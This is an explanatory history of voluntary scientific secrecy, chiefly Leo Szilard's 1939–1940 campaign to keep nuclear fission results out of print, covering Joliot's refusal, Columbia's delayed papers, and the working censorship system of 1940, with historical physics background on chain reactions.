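# Scientific secrecy from nuclear fission to AI: when voluntary restraint in research holds

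## How can research be kept secret, and what did physicists know about fission in 1939?

Scientific secrecy means deliberately keeping research results from people outside the group that found them. Governments impose it by law and companies by contract. Occasionally researchers exercise voluntary restraint, which means they withhold results or avoid certain research, without any law requiring it, because they fear what others would do with the results. The best-documented case concerns nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War. A few physicists saw that fission might lead to a bomb, and in the spring of 1939 they tried to stop their colleagues from publishing on it, but failed. A second attempt in the United States succeeded in 1940, and from 1942 the US government took over. Cryptographers,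 biologists and developers of artificial intelligence have since faced similar choices.

### Priority and the norm of openness

A scientist who keeps a discovery secret mainly gives up priority, the credit that goes to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, argued that scientists treat findings as common property. The discoverer has no say over who uses them and can claim only recognition, which depends on publication. This is why scientists have had long quarrels over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, an English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. The novelist Aldous Huxley admired Cavendish's genius but found such a man "selfish and anti-social".

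Merton inferred the norm from what scientists wrote and from what made them indignant, but he did not measure how often they followed it. In *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, David dates the rise of open science to the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries and describes it as a break with an older ethos of secrecy.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures what researchers lose by coming second in structural biology, where journals require teams to deposit each protein structure in a database that hides it until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before a rival's became public. The losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations, which still left them 44 per cent of the total for both papers. But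 the 822 structural biologists they surveyed expected a loss of 59 per cent, and put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was 3 per cent in the database. Someone deciding whether to hold back a paper acts on the expected loss, not the actual one. After losing a race, newcomers received 34 per cent fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16 per cent fewer for veterans. These figures come from one modern field in which most questions have a single right answer, so they are only a rough guide to the physics of 1939.

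### Secrecy to win credit and secrecy to prevent harm

Scientists had always kept some secrets, despite their tradition of openness. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a centuries-old habit of withholding results until they are ready, so that nobody spreads them in distorted form and no rival uses a hint to reach the next result first. This habit helps authors get credit for being first, and the secrecy ends when the paper appears. Secrecy meant to prevent harm has no natural end and deprives authors of that credit.

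Physicists attempted both kinds of secrecy within a fortnight in January 1939. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr heard about fission just before he sailed for the United States, and he hoped to keep the news quiet until the Europeans' papers came out, to protect their priority. The news slipped out at a Princeton journal club on 16 January. On 27 January John Dunning of Columbia University, whose group had just confirmed fission, wrote in his notebook that its members would keep the result "rigorously quiet", because the release of atomic energy could have grave international consequences. By then Bohr and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi had already announced the discovery at a conference in Washington. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, who reprint the entry in *Nuclear Fission* (1986), think that suppression had no chance at that stage anyway, because independent groups often make the same discovery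 at about the same time.

A journal can record the date a paper arrives and delay publishing it, so that the author can later prove who was first. Physicists proposed this in 1939 and used it in 1940. It only partly resolves the conflict between secrecy and credit, because a recorded date does little to help a young physicist find a job.

### The forms of control, from weakest to strongest

In the mildest form of secrecy, a single author holds back their own work. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone knew of fission. He filed patents on the idea in Britain from 1934 and assigned the rights to the Admiralty, which kept it secret. Badash and colleagues interpret this as a way of preventing publication. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted to interest the authorities, which he failed to do (Grace, *Interview with Alex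 Wellerstein*, 2014). Whatever his motive, the patent did not oblige anyone who had the same idea independently to keep it secret.

A group can also agree to withhold results. The agreement holds only while every laboratory able to get the result takes part and complies, and a member who publishes loses little beyond the goodwill of the others. Under prepublication review, editors or a committee check papers before they appear and decide whether to print them. How well this works depends on gatekeepers, the people or bodies that most results in a field must pass through. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, was one, since nearly all important American physics papers went through his office. A funder can set conditions on what its grantees publish and stop funding those who break them. Finally, a government can impose secrecy through classification and enforce it with criminal penalties.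 The United States has a special category for nuclear weapons information, Restricted Data, which *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, in Physics Today, traces to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

American fission research passed through most of these forms in about four years. In Wellerstein's account, physicists first censored themselves individually, then moved to "community censorship" through the physics journals. The work next became secret under the civilian government bodies that funded it, and by 1943 it was under military secrecy. The changes were gradual, and the people who set up the early stages expected those stages to be temporary.

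These controls all apply to research that somebody is doing. Withholding means doing the work but keeping some or all of the results from publication, while forgoing means not doing the work at all, for a time or for good. The holders of a withheld result can still use it, and a spy or a careless colleague can pass it on. Forgoing the work leaves no result to leak, but the group never learns whether the danger was real. Rediscovery, in which another group independently finds the same result, can undo either approach.

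With Hitler in power, few physicists in 1939 would have thought it prudent to forgo fission research. Szilard wanted both secrecy and faster experiments. That July, *Scientific American* argued that physicists who dropped the subject would only be leaving it to the "world conquerors". Badash and colleagues collected several refusals, all from after 1939. Joseph Platt of the University of Rochester turned down bomb work and went into radar. Volney Wilson at Chicago asked to be taken off chain-reaction calculations, then changed his mind after Pearl Harbor.

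### Fission and the chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Because a nucleus does not repel neutrons, they can enter it easily. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that a uranium nucleus behaves rather like a drop of liquid. The extra neutron makes it stretch, the positive charges at the two ends repel each other, and the nucleus breaks at its narrow middle. Each break releases about 200 million electron volts (a unit of energy on the atomic scale), while the most energetic chemical reactions release a few electron volts.

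A single fission is still far too small to matter. To get energy in quantity, the neutrons that fly out of one splitting nucleus must split further nuclei, which is a chain reaction. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the United States government's 1945 account of the bomb project, lists four things that can happen to a neutron. It may escape from the uranium, or an impurity may absorb it, or uranium may absorb it without splitting, or it may cause a fission. Call the average number of neutrons released per fission ν, and the share of them that cause another fission p. The reaction sustains itself only if

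ν × p ≥ 1.

If each fission released an average of only one neutron (ν = 1), any loss of neutrons would stop the chain reaction. If ν were two, half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission to sustain it; at 3.5, fewer than a third would. When each fission causes more than one other on average, the reaction grows exponentially. If every fission caused two more, about eighty doublings would split all the nuclei in a kilogram of fissionable uranium, releasing as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT.

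In early 1939 physicists needed to find ν, the number of neutrons released per fission. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, exposed 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide to slowed neutrons and counted the fast ones that came out. Their detector gave about 50 pulses a minute, but only 5 when a cadmium sheet kept the slow neutrons away from the uranium. They attributed the difference to fission. From a second measurement, using a chamber lined with a thick layer of uranium oxide, they calculated that about 800,000 fissions a minute occurred in the whole sample. After correcting for the detector's geometry and sensitivity, they arrived at about two neutrons per fission, which they called a rough estimate. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris got 3.5, and the true figure is about 2.5.

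Size also matters, because neutrons escape through the surface while fission occurs throughout the volume. A larger lump therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical size, neutron production equals loss.

The harder obstacle is the composition of natural uranium. The metal is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but do not split uranium-238. Fission releases fast neutrons, and as they slow down inside the metal, they pass through a range of intermediate speeds at which uranium-238 absorbs many of them.

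One way around this is to place a moderator, a material made of light atoms, between lumps of uranium. Neutrons slow down as they bounce off the light nuclei, and re-enter the uranium slow enough to split uranium-235. The moderator must absorb almost no neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so the main candidates were heavy water, beryllium and carbon in the form of graphite. This kind of arrangement is a nuclear reactor, and it produces steady power.

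A bomb needs a reaction fast enough to finish before the device blows itself apart. One way to get this is to remove the uranium-238 and use fast neutrons to split nearly pure uranium-235. But isotopes of an element are chemically identical, and in 1940 nobody had separated any on a large scale except those of hydrogen. The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps, first into neptunium and then into plutonium, which fissions about as easily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, it can be extracted chemically. The question of which material makes a good moderator for a reactor therefore mattered for weapons too.

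### What was in print by the spring of 1940

Weart's partial list of the bomb's many "secrets" is the best guide to what secrecy could still protect. The table follows his list, with some dates from the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*.

| Step | Who took it | When | Published by spring 1940? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardment can make ordinary elements radioactive | Joliot and Irène Curie (Paris); Fermi (Rome) | 1934 | Yes |
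| Neutrons split uranium | Hahn, Strassmann, Meitner, Frisch | December 1938 | Yes |
| Fission releases neutrons, two or more each time | Joliot's group; two teams at Columbia | March–April 1939 | Yes |
| Uranium-235 is the isotope that slow neutrons split | Bohr, then Bohr and John Wheeler | February–March 1939 | Yes, with experimental proof in March and April 1940 |
| A reactor will run, given a suitable moderator | Szilard; Joliot's group; Werner Heisenberg (Germany); Soviet groups | June 1939–February 1940 | No |
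| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Herbert Anderson and Fermi (Columbia) | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can make plutonium | Louis Turner (Princeton) | May 1940 | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls (Birmingham) | Early 1940 | No |

No single line in the table is the secret of the atomic bomb. Anyone who read the journals knew that a bomb was conceivable. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the 1945 government account, says that nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by December 1939, and it lists eleven findings as generally known in America and abroad by June 1940. But readers of the journals could not tell whether a bomb was practical. According to the report, the generally known value of ν was somewhere between one and three, which left the prospects anywhere from hopeless to easy, and equally able physicists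 often made conflicting predictions. The unpublished facts were mostly ones that would persuade a government to pay for an attempt. Even among these, physicists in four countries had separately reached the conclusion about reactors, so withholding it in one country protected rather little.

Physicists openly discussed the possibility of an explosion as well as basic physics. Adler and von Halban (1939) raised the danger in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*, published in *Nature* in May 1939. The next month Siegfried Flügge, of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published a calculation that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in under a ten-thousandth of a second.

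Peierls's case shows how hard it was to tell which papers were dangerous. In June 1939 he wrote a paper on critical mass but hesitated to publish it because he did not want to draw attention to such a delicate subject. He went ahead once he was satisfied that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would separate uranium-235 in useful amounts. Less than a year later, he and Frisch calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, and they put this result in a secret memorandum.

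## Why did the attempt to keep fission results secret fail in 1939?

The attempt failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris would not join it, and Columbia University then released the papers it had withheld. By that time Leo Szilard and a few other refugees had persuaded most of the physicists they approached in the United States and Britain. But their plan needed the consent of every laboratory with results to publish, and they proposed it to the French two weeks after the French had published the first important result.

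### The secret patent and the proposal of 1935

Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, dated his idea of a chain reaction to September 1933, when he was living in London as a refugee from Germany. The newspapers had reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called talk of industrial atomic energy "moonshine". As Szilard crossed a street, he realized that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going, if there was enough of it in one place. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he knew that such a reaction might be used in bombs.

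Szilard had no such element. His first candidate, beryllium, looked unstable only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. Few of the people he approached were enthusiastic, and the historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by Grace, thinks they had good reason. The patent Szilard applied for in 1934 depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and it mixed one good idea with several bad ones. It also did him some harm because, according to Weart, British physicists suspected that he was after money, which offended their idea of disinterested science.

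Szilard wrote in a 1957 letter that he had wanted his patent kept secret because a chain reaction could set off violent explosions, and that in Britain an inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government. He was recalling events more than twenty years old, but he had also warned the British government in the 1930s about explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. That warning would have served equally well to attract official interest, so it does not settle what he mainly wanted. The War Office (1935) arranged for him to explain his ideas at its research department in Woolwich, then wrote that it saw no reason to keep the specification secret. The Admiralty accepted the patent and sealed it in 1936.

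On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. The news of fission changed his mind, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal.

His other idea was an agreement among physicists, which he proposed in 1935 to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Physicists would share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The leading British physicists did think it premature, and this did no harm at the time, because the chain reactions Szilard then had in mind could not have worked. He returned to the plan in 1939 with few changes.

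### Fermi's objection and two letters to Joliot

Szilard heard about fission in early January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton. He wanted to reach Joliot and Enrico Fermi at once, because they were the most likely to ask whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. A feverish cold kept him in bed for a week or more, and meanwhile Fermi discussed the possibility of a chain reaction at the Washington conference. Szilard then asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the subject should stay secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

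When Rabi and Szilard went to ask Fermi why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi pressed him, and he put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it. Fermi and Szilard disagreed about both the odds and who had to prove their case before anyone interfered with publication.

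Szilard wrote to Joliot partly because of a misunderstanding. In late January a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram to the physicist George Placzek from Hans von Halban, a member of Joliot's team. It read "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard assumed that Joliot was looking for neutrons from fission and wanted to keep the work quiet temporarily. Weart established that Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when Placzek left Paris, and nobody knows what the telegram was about. But Szilard had guessed correctly what Joliot was now doing.

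Szilard already knew Joliot, who had offered him the use of a high-voltage laboratory for an experiment (Joliot 1937), but his letter to Joliot of 2 February 1939 was very tentative. He said he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might have to send in some weeks. Szilard wrote that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible and might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Some physicists in New York had discussed stopping publication and asking British and French colleagues to do the same, but had decided nothing. He added that if Joliot himself concluded that certain matters should stay unpublished, the Americans would take his opinion seriously.

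When the French team published, Joliot had received only a notice from Szilard that a plea for censorship might follow. Szilard had not asked him to withhold anything, although Badash and colleagues write that the team published in disregard of his plea.

Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was trying to understand uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. He asked for help for another Italian refugee and did not mention secrecy. Joliot therefore had a worried private letter from Szilard, who had no post at Columbia, and an ordinary one from the leading nuclear physicist there, who was evidently working on the same problem. No cable came. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris team, recalled that they thought Szilard had probably abandoned the idea, and that they "simply published."

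### The same experiment in Paris and New York

Joliot had just learned how quickly others could repeat his work. In *Lew Kowarski's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1964), Kowarski describes how Joliot detected the fragments of split uranium on 26 January 1939 with an elegant experiment of his own. When Kowarski congratulated him on a first-rate discovery, Joliot said he was quite sure that somebody had already made it elsewhere. He was right, because Otto Frisch had done so in Copenhagen, and American laboratories were confirming it that week.

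The search for neutrons went much the same way. Fission neutrons were hard to detect because the neutrons used to cause fission swamped the few it released. One of the two Paris experiments got round this by counting only fast neutrons, as Szilard and Walter Zinn did at Columbia. Kowarski remembered the first Paris result as coming eight days before Fermi's and the second eight days after it. The work was also cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. With Zinn's apparatus already built, the measurement took one afternoon.

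Whether an agreement could have held depends partly on how many laboratories were in the race. Both groups believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question. Weart thinks they were wrong, because he finds no third group doing a similar experiment. But Badash and colleagues quote letters from early February in which Ernest Lawrence, the head of the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, reported that his colleague Luis Alvarez had been looking for neutrons from fission. The field was small, but the French had some basis for believing they had rivals.

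### Columbia delays its papers

The Columbia physicists finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. They mailed two papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. On 19 March, Szilard and Fermi met in Washington with Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee. Szilard and Teller wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's wish. He agreed to arrange for the journal to hold the papers indefinitely.

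Before they left Washington, they learned that the French team had reported in the 18 March issue of *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was now no secret to keep. Szilard answered that the report was just the first step, since nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. He also thought Columbia could persuade the French to stop publishing by continuing to withhold its own results, because Joliot would be at a disadvantage if the Americans knew his results and he did not know theirs.

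Szilard's argument had little force because the French did not need Columbia's data. Within three weeks they had an estimate of their own. A group that published alone would also get all the credit. Wigner acknowledged in a letter to the British physicist Paul Dirac that American scientists knew their interests might suffer if others published while they held back. Columbia's silence would have failed in its main purpose anyway, because German physicists could still read the French papers in *Nature*.

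Fermi was not persuaded, but he agreed to leave the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who hesitated for some weeks.

### The scheme of 31 March

Szilard's friends used the time to approach Paris directly. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee and a close friend of Halban's, sent Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. Weisskopf later said they had thought the attempt hopeless but felt obliged to try.

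Under their scheme, physicists would still send papers to journals, and the date of arrival would certify who had been first. This certified date was the main addition to the 1935 plan. The journals would not print the papers until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark so that research could continue there. Weisskopf did not say who would decide when publication was safe, or what would happen if a laboratory broke the agreement.

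On the same day, he cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, that there was a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe. He asked whether *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* would cooperate, and Wigner wrote to ask Dirac to support Blackett. The organisers also approached American laboratories by letter and word of mouth. Weart pieced together most of the responses from their correspondence.

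| Person or group | Position in early April 1939 |
|---|---|
| Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, Britain | Supported the plan and expected the British journals to cooperate |
| Merle Tuve's group, Carnegie Institution, Washington | Promised to withhold future papers |
| John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review* | Knew of the plan and could put other authors in touch with the organisers |
| Maurice Goldhaber, University of Illinois | Promised secrecy |
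| Ernest Lawrence, Berkeley | Had probably heard of the plan |
| Niels Bohr, then visiting Princeton | Agreed, with doubts |
| Enrico Fermi, Columbia | Opposed secrecy but left the decision to Pegram |
| Frédéric Joliot, Paris | Refused |

Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought physicists could hardly keep important results from military experts, since the subject was already public. He nevertheless drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing on chain reactions until it had cabled him the results and received an answer. He seems not to have sent it straight away. In a discussion at Princeton on 16 April, he was still arguing that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country" because it was so difficult to separate enough uranium-235.

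The plan to keep fission results secret had prominent supporters, but most of them had little to give up. Blackett, Cockcroft and Bohr, for example, had no measurements of the neutrons from fission to withhold. Fermi at Columbia and Joliot in Paris had these measurements, and neither believed in the plan.

### Refusal and publication

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They pointed out that Szilard had never sent the cable he had promised. They had also learned that Science Service, an American science news agency, had told the press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts, a member of Tuve's group.

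Szilard answered the next day that the neutrons Roberts had seen were harmless and that Tuve's group had since promised to cooperate. The radioactive fragments emit these neutrons some seconds after fission. He then asked whether Joliot would delay his own papers or thought that everyone should now publish everything, which invited Joliot to decide for both sides of the Atlantic. Szilard didn't mention the support of Blackett, Cockcroft, Bohr and Tate, although Weisskopf had told Halban that he was contacting Blackett and Dirac. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and was in favor of publishing now.

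Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. According to Szilard, Pegram relied on a mistake by Rabi, who had visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news was already out. Szilard had in fact told Goldhaber himself, in confidence. Pegram also did not know how many people outside France had agreed to the plan, because the organisers worked through private letters. Rabi had warned Szilard that nobody else at Columbia wanted secrecy and that his position there would become impossible. Szilard was only a guest in the department, with permission to experiment for three months.

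On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. The *Physical Review* printed the two Columbia papers on 15 April, and the French paper appeared on 22 April. The French estimate was between three and four, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was, since the true value is about 2.5. Columbia's lower estimate made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

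### Why did the French refuse?

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, Smyth writes that Joliot refused to join the agreement "apparently because of" one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined. Weart instead emphasises two Science Service news releases, which he treats as one reason among several. Both accounts probably refer to Roberts's work on delayed neutrons, which his group had published in the *Physical Review*. But Joliot's cable mentions the press and not the journal, which favours Weart. Smyth also lists Fermi among the physicists who pressed for restricting publication, when Fermi had in fact resisted it, so his account is a poor guide to which physicists supported restriction.

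Joliot gave his reasons in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that the request had embarrassed him, since he was certainly among the first to understand the motives behind it. But he said that his team and the people Szilard had contacted were not the only ones working on the problem, and that French and foreign journals and newspapers had already explained what fission could mean for energy. He insisted that these were his only reasons. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

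Taken literally, that condition was impossible to meet, because German laboratories were likely to take up the question and the plan was meant to keep the results from them. Joliot may have meant only the laboratories of friendly countries, in which case he was asking for roughly what Szilard was trying to organize. It is unclear from the letter which he meant.

Weart's longer list of reasons draws partly on what team members said decades later. One reason was Joliot's belief in the international fellowship of scientists, which gave him little sympathy for secrecy. He certainly held that belief, but it cannot have been decisive on its own, because he told Szilard he could accept a pact, and French scientists withheld fission papers without much difficulty once war broke out in September.

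Competition probably mattered more. The French knew from Fermi's letter that they were in a race, and Weisskopf's telegram of 31 March opened with the news that American papers on the same subject had reached the *Physical Review* before the French note appeared. He meant this as evidence of restraint, but a rival could just as easily have read it as a claim to have been first. A certified date would have protected the French only if everyone else kept to the agreement, and they could hardly count on that.

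The French also expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and feared that they would struggle to finance its development if others published first. Kowarski recalled that Joliot visited Union Minière, which supplied uranium from the Belgian Congo, in Brussels and reached some initial agreements on future industrial work. Kowarski did not date the visit, so it may have come after the refusal.

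The French were also sceptical of the people making the proposal. As far as they knew, the pact was the work of two Central European refugees loosely attached to Columbia. They underestimated its support, since Blackett, Cockcroft, Bohr and Tuve's group had all joined or were about to. But the French could judge only by what reached Paris, and neither Bohr nor Fermi had written in support. Weart thinks a letter from either of them, or from a leading American, might have made the scheme more plausible. Bohr might well have written one, but Fermi would have had to recommend a policy he considered wrong.

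The French reasoned correctly about the danger from what they knew. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it ever came, and a bomb made of natural uranium was impractical because it would have weighed tons. They had not considered separating uranium-235 in quantity, and nobody had yet discovered plutonium. Even Szilard told Weisskopf at the end of March that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. He and Joliot imagined much the same device but disagreed about how much disruption it justified.

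Another objection was that manuscripts passing between laboratories in four countries would eventually reach Germany or the Soviet Union. The campaign's own history gives this objection some support. The campaign began with a telegram that a secretary opened by mistake, and Pegram abandoned the effort after hearing of an apparent leak in Illinois.

On 24 February Science Service issued a news release, with a headline about exploding uranium atoms, that quoted Fermi on the possibility of a chain reaction. A second release, on 16 March, described the French discovery of neutrons as "comparable with, and a confirmation of" Roberts's result. This was wrong, because Roberts had not seen the neutrons that could drive a chain reaction. Weart thinks the French very likely read the second release and resented it. The mistake may have hardened their attitude, but it does not explain their final refusal,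 because Szilard had by then told them what Roberts had actually found and Joliot still chose to publish.

### How close did the plan come to success?

Weart concludes that the plan came "within an inch of success", which is plausible if success means an agreement. Outside France, the key people had consented or were willing to wait for a decision, and the journal was holding Columbia's papers. In Europe, the agreement would have had to last only five months, until war broke out and scientists in Britain and France stopped publishing on fission anyway.

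It is much less clear that an agreement would have kept the secret. By 31 March any reader of *Nature* knew that fission releases neutrons, and *Science News Letter* had already mentioned the possibility of explosions on 11 February, though it told readers to discount it. At the end of April, physicists at a meeting in Washington argued in front of reporters about whether an experiment could blow up miles of landscape. The main fact left to protect was the number of neutrons per fission. Two groups had estimated it within weeks of each other using modest equipment, and the agreement would not have bound anyone in Germany or the Soviet Union who tried to do the same. An agreement could have delayed others by some months, which might have mattered on the eve of a war, but it could not have hidden the idea of a chain reaction.

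If Szilard had made a definite proposal to Joliot in early February, it might have covered the fact that fission releases neutrons as well as the number released. But he had no evidence then that fission released any, and Fermi would not support him. Detecting the neutrons made the danger credible, but it also gave two competing groups a result to publish, and the French published theirs before Columbia could agree on a policy.

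In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein credits the campaign with "a modest amount of success", since Szilard persuaded American, British and Danish scientists not to publish on chain reactions. He adds that, although the campaign failed, it got physicists thinking about weapons and created their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Szilard had not given up on an agreement. On 5 July 1939 he wrote to Joliot that, as far as he could see, the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. He thought physicists might still halt certain types of publication if the need arose, as "a sort of second line of defense".

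## Why did voluntary censorship succeed in the United States in 1940?

By the summer of 1940, American physicists had a working system, which no law required, for keeping fission papers out of print. It succeeded mainly because the war had already stopped their European rivals from publishing, and because journal editors now sent papers to a committee instead of relying on each author to recognize the danger. It took most of a year to put the system in place, and in the meantime Szilard asked the government for help and persuaded individual physicists to withhold results.

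When the war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of even slight military interest. Weart found that scientists in neutral countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, went on publishing almost as before. For some months the Americans had little new to keep secret. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard calls it incredible that nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

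### The government leaves censorship to the physicists

In October 1939, after a letter from Albert Einstein that Szilard had drafted, President Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, chaired by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped the committee would take charge of secrecy, and he sent Briggs a proposal that went beyond the scheme of 1939. He wrote that a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself" made a real sacrifice by not publishing, and that nobody should ask it of him without offering compensation. He suggested adding to the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia.

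The committee did very little about this or any other matter. At its first meeting the Army's representative, Colonel Keith Adamson, told the physicists it was naive to think they could help national defence with a new explosive, because morale, not weapons, won wars. Wigner replied that in that case the Army's budget could perhaps be cut. Adamson then promised them $2,000 for graphite. The committee eventually raised the sum to $6,000, but Columbia did not have the money until the following spring.

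Szilard brought up secrecy again when the committee met on 27 April 1940. Admiral Harold Bowen, who attended as an observer, suggested that the scientists working on uranium get together and impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary. Officials were quicker to keep secrets from the physicists. According to Szilard, Briggs had first planned to hold a meeting that spring without him or Fermi, on the ground that the matter was secret, although they had produced the figures under discussion.

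### Four results held back, February to May 1940

Szilard began by delaying a paper of his own. Early in 1940 he read a report by Joliot's group and concluded that a mixture of uranium and water came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He thought that replacing the water with graphite would be enough to make it work. Fermi, asked what he thought of the French paper, said "Not much." Szilard then wrote up detailed calculations for a reactor of uranium and carbon. He sent the *Physical Review* a short version on 6 February and the full paper on 14 February, and arranged for the journal to wait for his permission before printing.

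Weart treats this as the one step towards secrecy that lay entirely within Szilard's power, but it also put pressure on the government. In his notes for a memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard called it "drastic action". He and Einstein agreed to tell officials that he would publish the paper unless they asked him to withhold it and did something about uranium. In his letter of 7 March, which reached Roosevelt through the economist Alexander Sachs, Einstein warned that the work would "appear in print unless they are held up". Szilard probably would not have carried out the threat, since he had argued for secrecy for more than a year. But the committee did meet again, and it asked him to defer publication. Officials were therefore willing to ask this of one author who had invited the request, though they would not set a rule for everyone else.

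In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who had worked with Fermi on fission from the beginning, to hold back his doctoral thesis. The thesis, on neutron absorption in uranium, was already in proof. Anderson was the kind of physicist Szilard had wanted to compensate.

Columbia then bought graphite with the committee's money, and Fermi and Anderson used it to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They found that it absorbs very few, which meant that a graphite reactor might well work. When Szilard suggested keeping the value out of print, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. The next time Szilard dropped in, Fermi told him that Pegram had come to see him and thought they should not publish the value. "From that point on, secrecy was on," Szilard recalled. Fermi had also deferred to others in 1939, but that time Pegram had decided in favour of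 publishing.

Szilard does not explain why Pegram changed his mind, but news of German uranium research may have influenced him. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* places the carbon result between the committee's late April meeting, which Pegram attended, and the middle of May. Those at the meeting knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium. Pegram had had no such news in March 1939. His decision kept the carbon measurement from German physicists, who later got it wrong.

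The fourth result came from outside Columbia. On 27 May the Princeton physicist Turner (1940), in *Letter to Leo Szilard*, enclosed a draft letter to the *Physical Review* about obtaining atomic energy from uranium-238. He had worked out that a reactor would make the element now called plutonium, and he expected it to be fissionable. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this. Turner considered the idea too speculative to do any harm, but he left others to judge that. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, and Weart notes that he implied an official move to withhold papers. At the time there was only the committee's request about Szilard's own work. Turner asked the journal to delay his letter.

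Szilard's method worked only when he heard about a result in time. Three of the four results came from his circle at Columbia, and the fourth reached him because its author wrote to ask.

### McMillan and Abelson publish

On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* published "Radioactive Element 93", a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that some of it turned into a new element, now called neptunium. This was the first step in the process that Turner had predicted. Physicists interested in fission, including some in Britain, protested the letter's publication.

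McMillan and Abelson were studying elements heavier than uranium and, according to Weart, failed to see that their work had anything to do with fission. They had not defied anybody, but even willing authors cannot withhold a result they do not recognise as dangerous, so an agreement among authors could not have stopped their paper.

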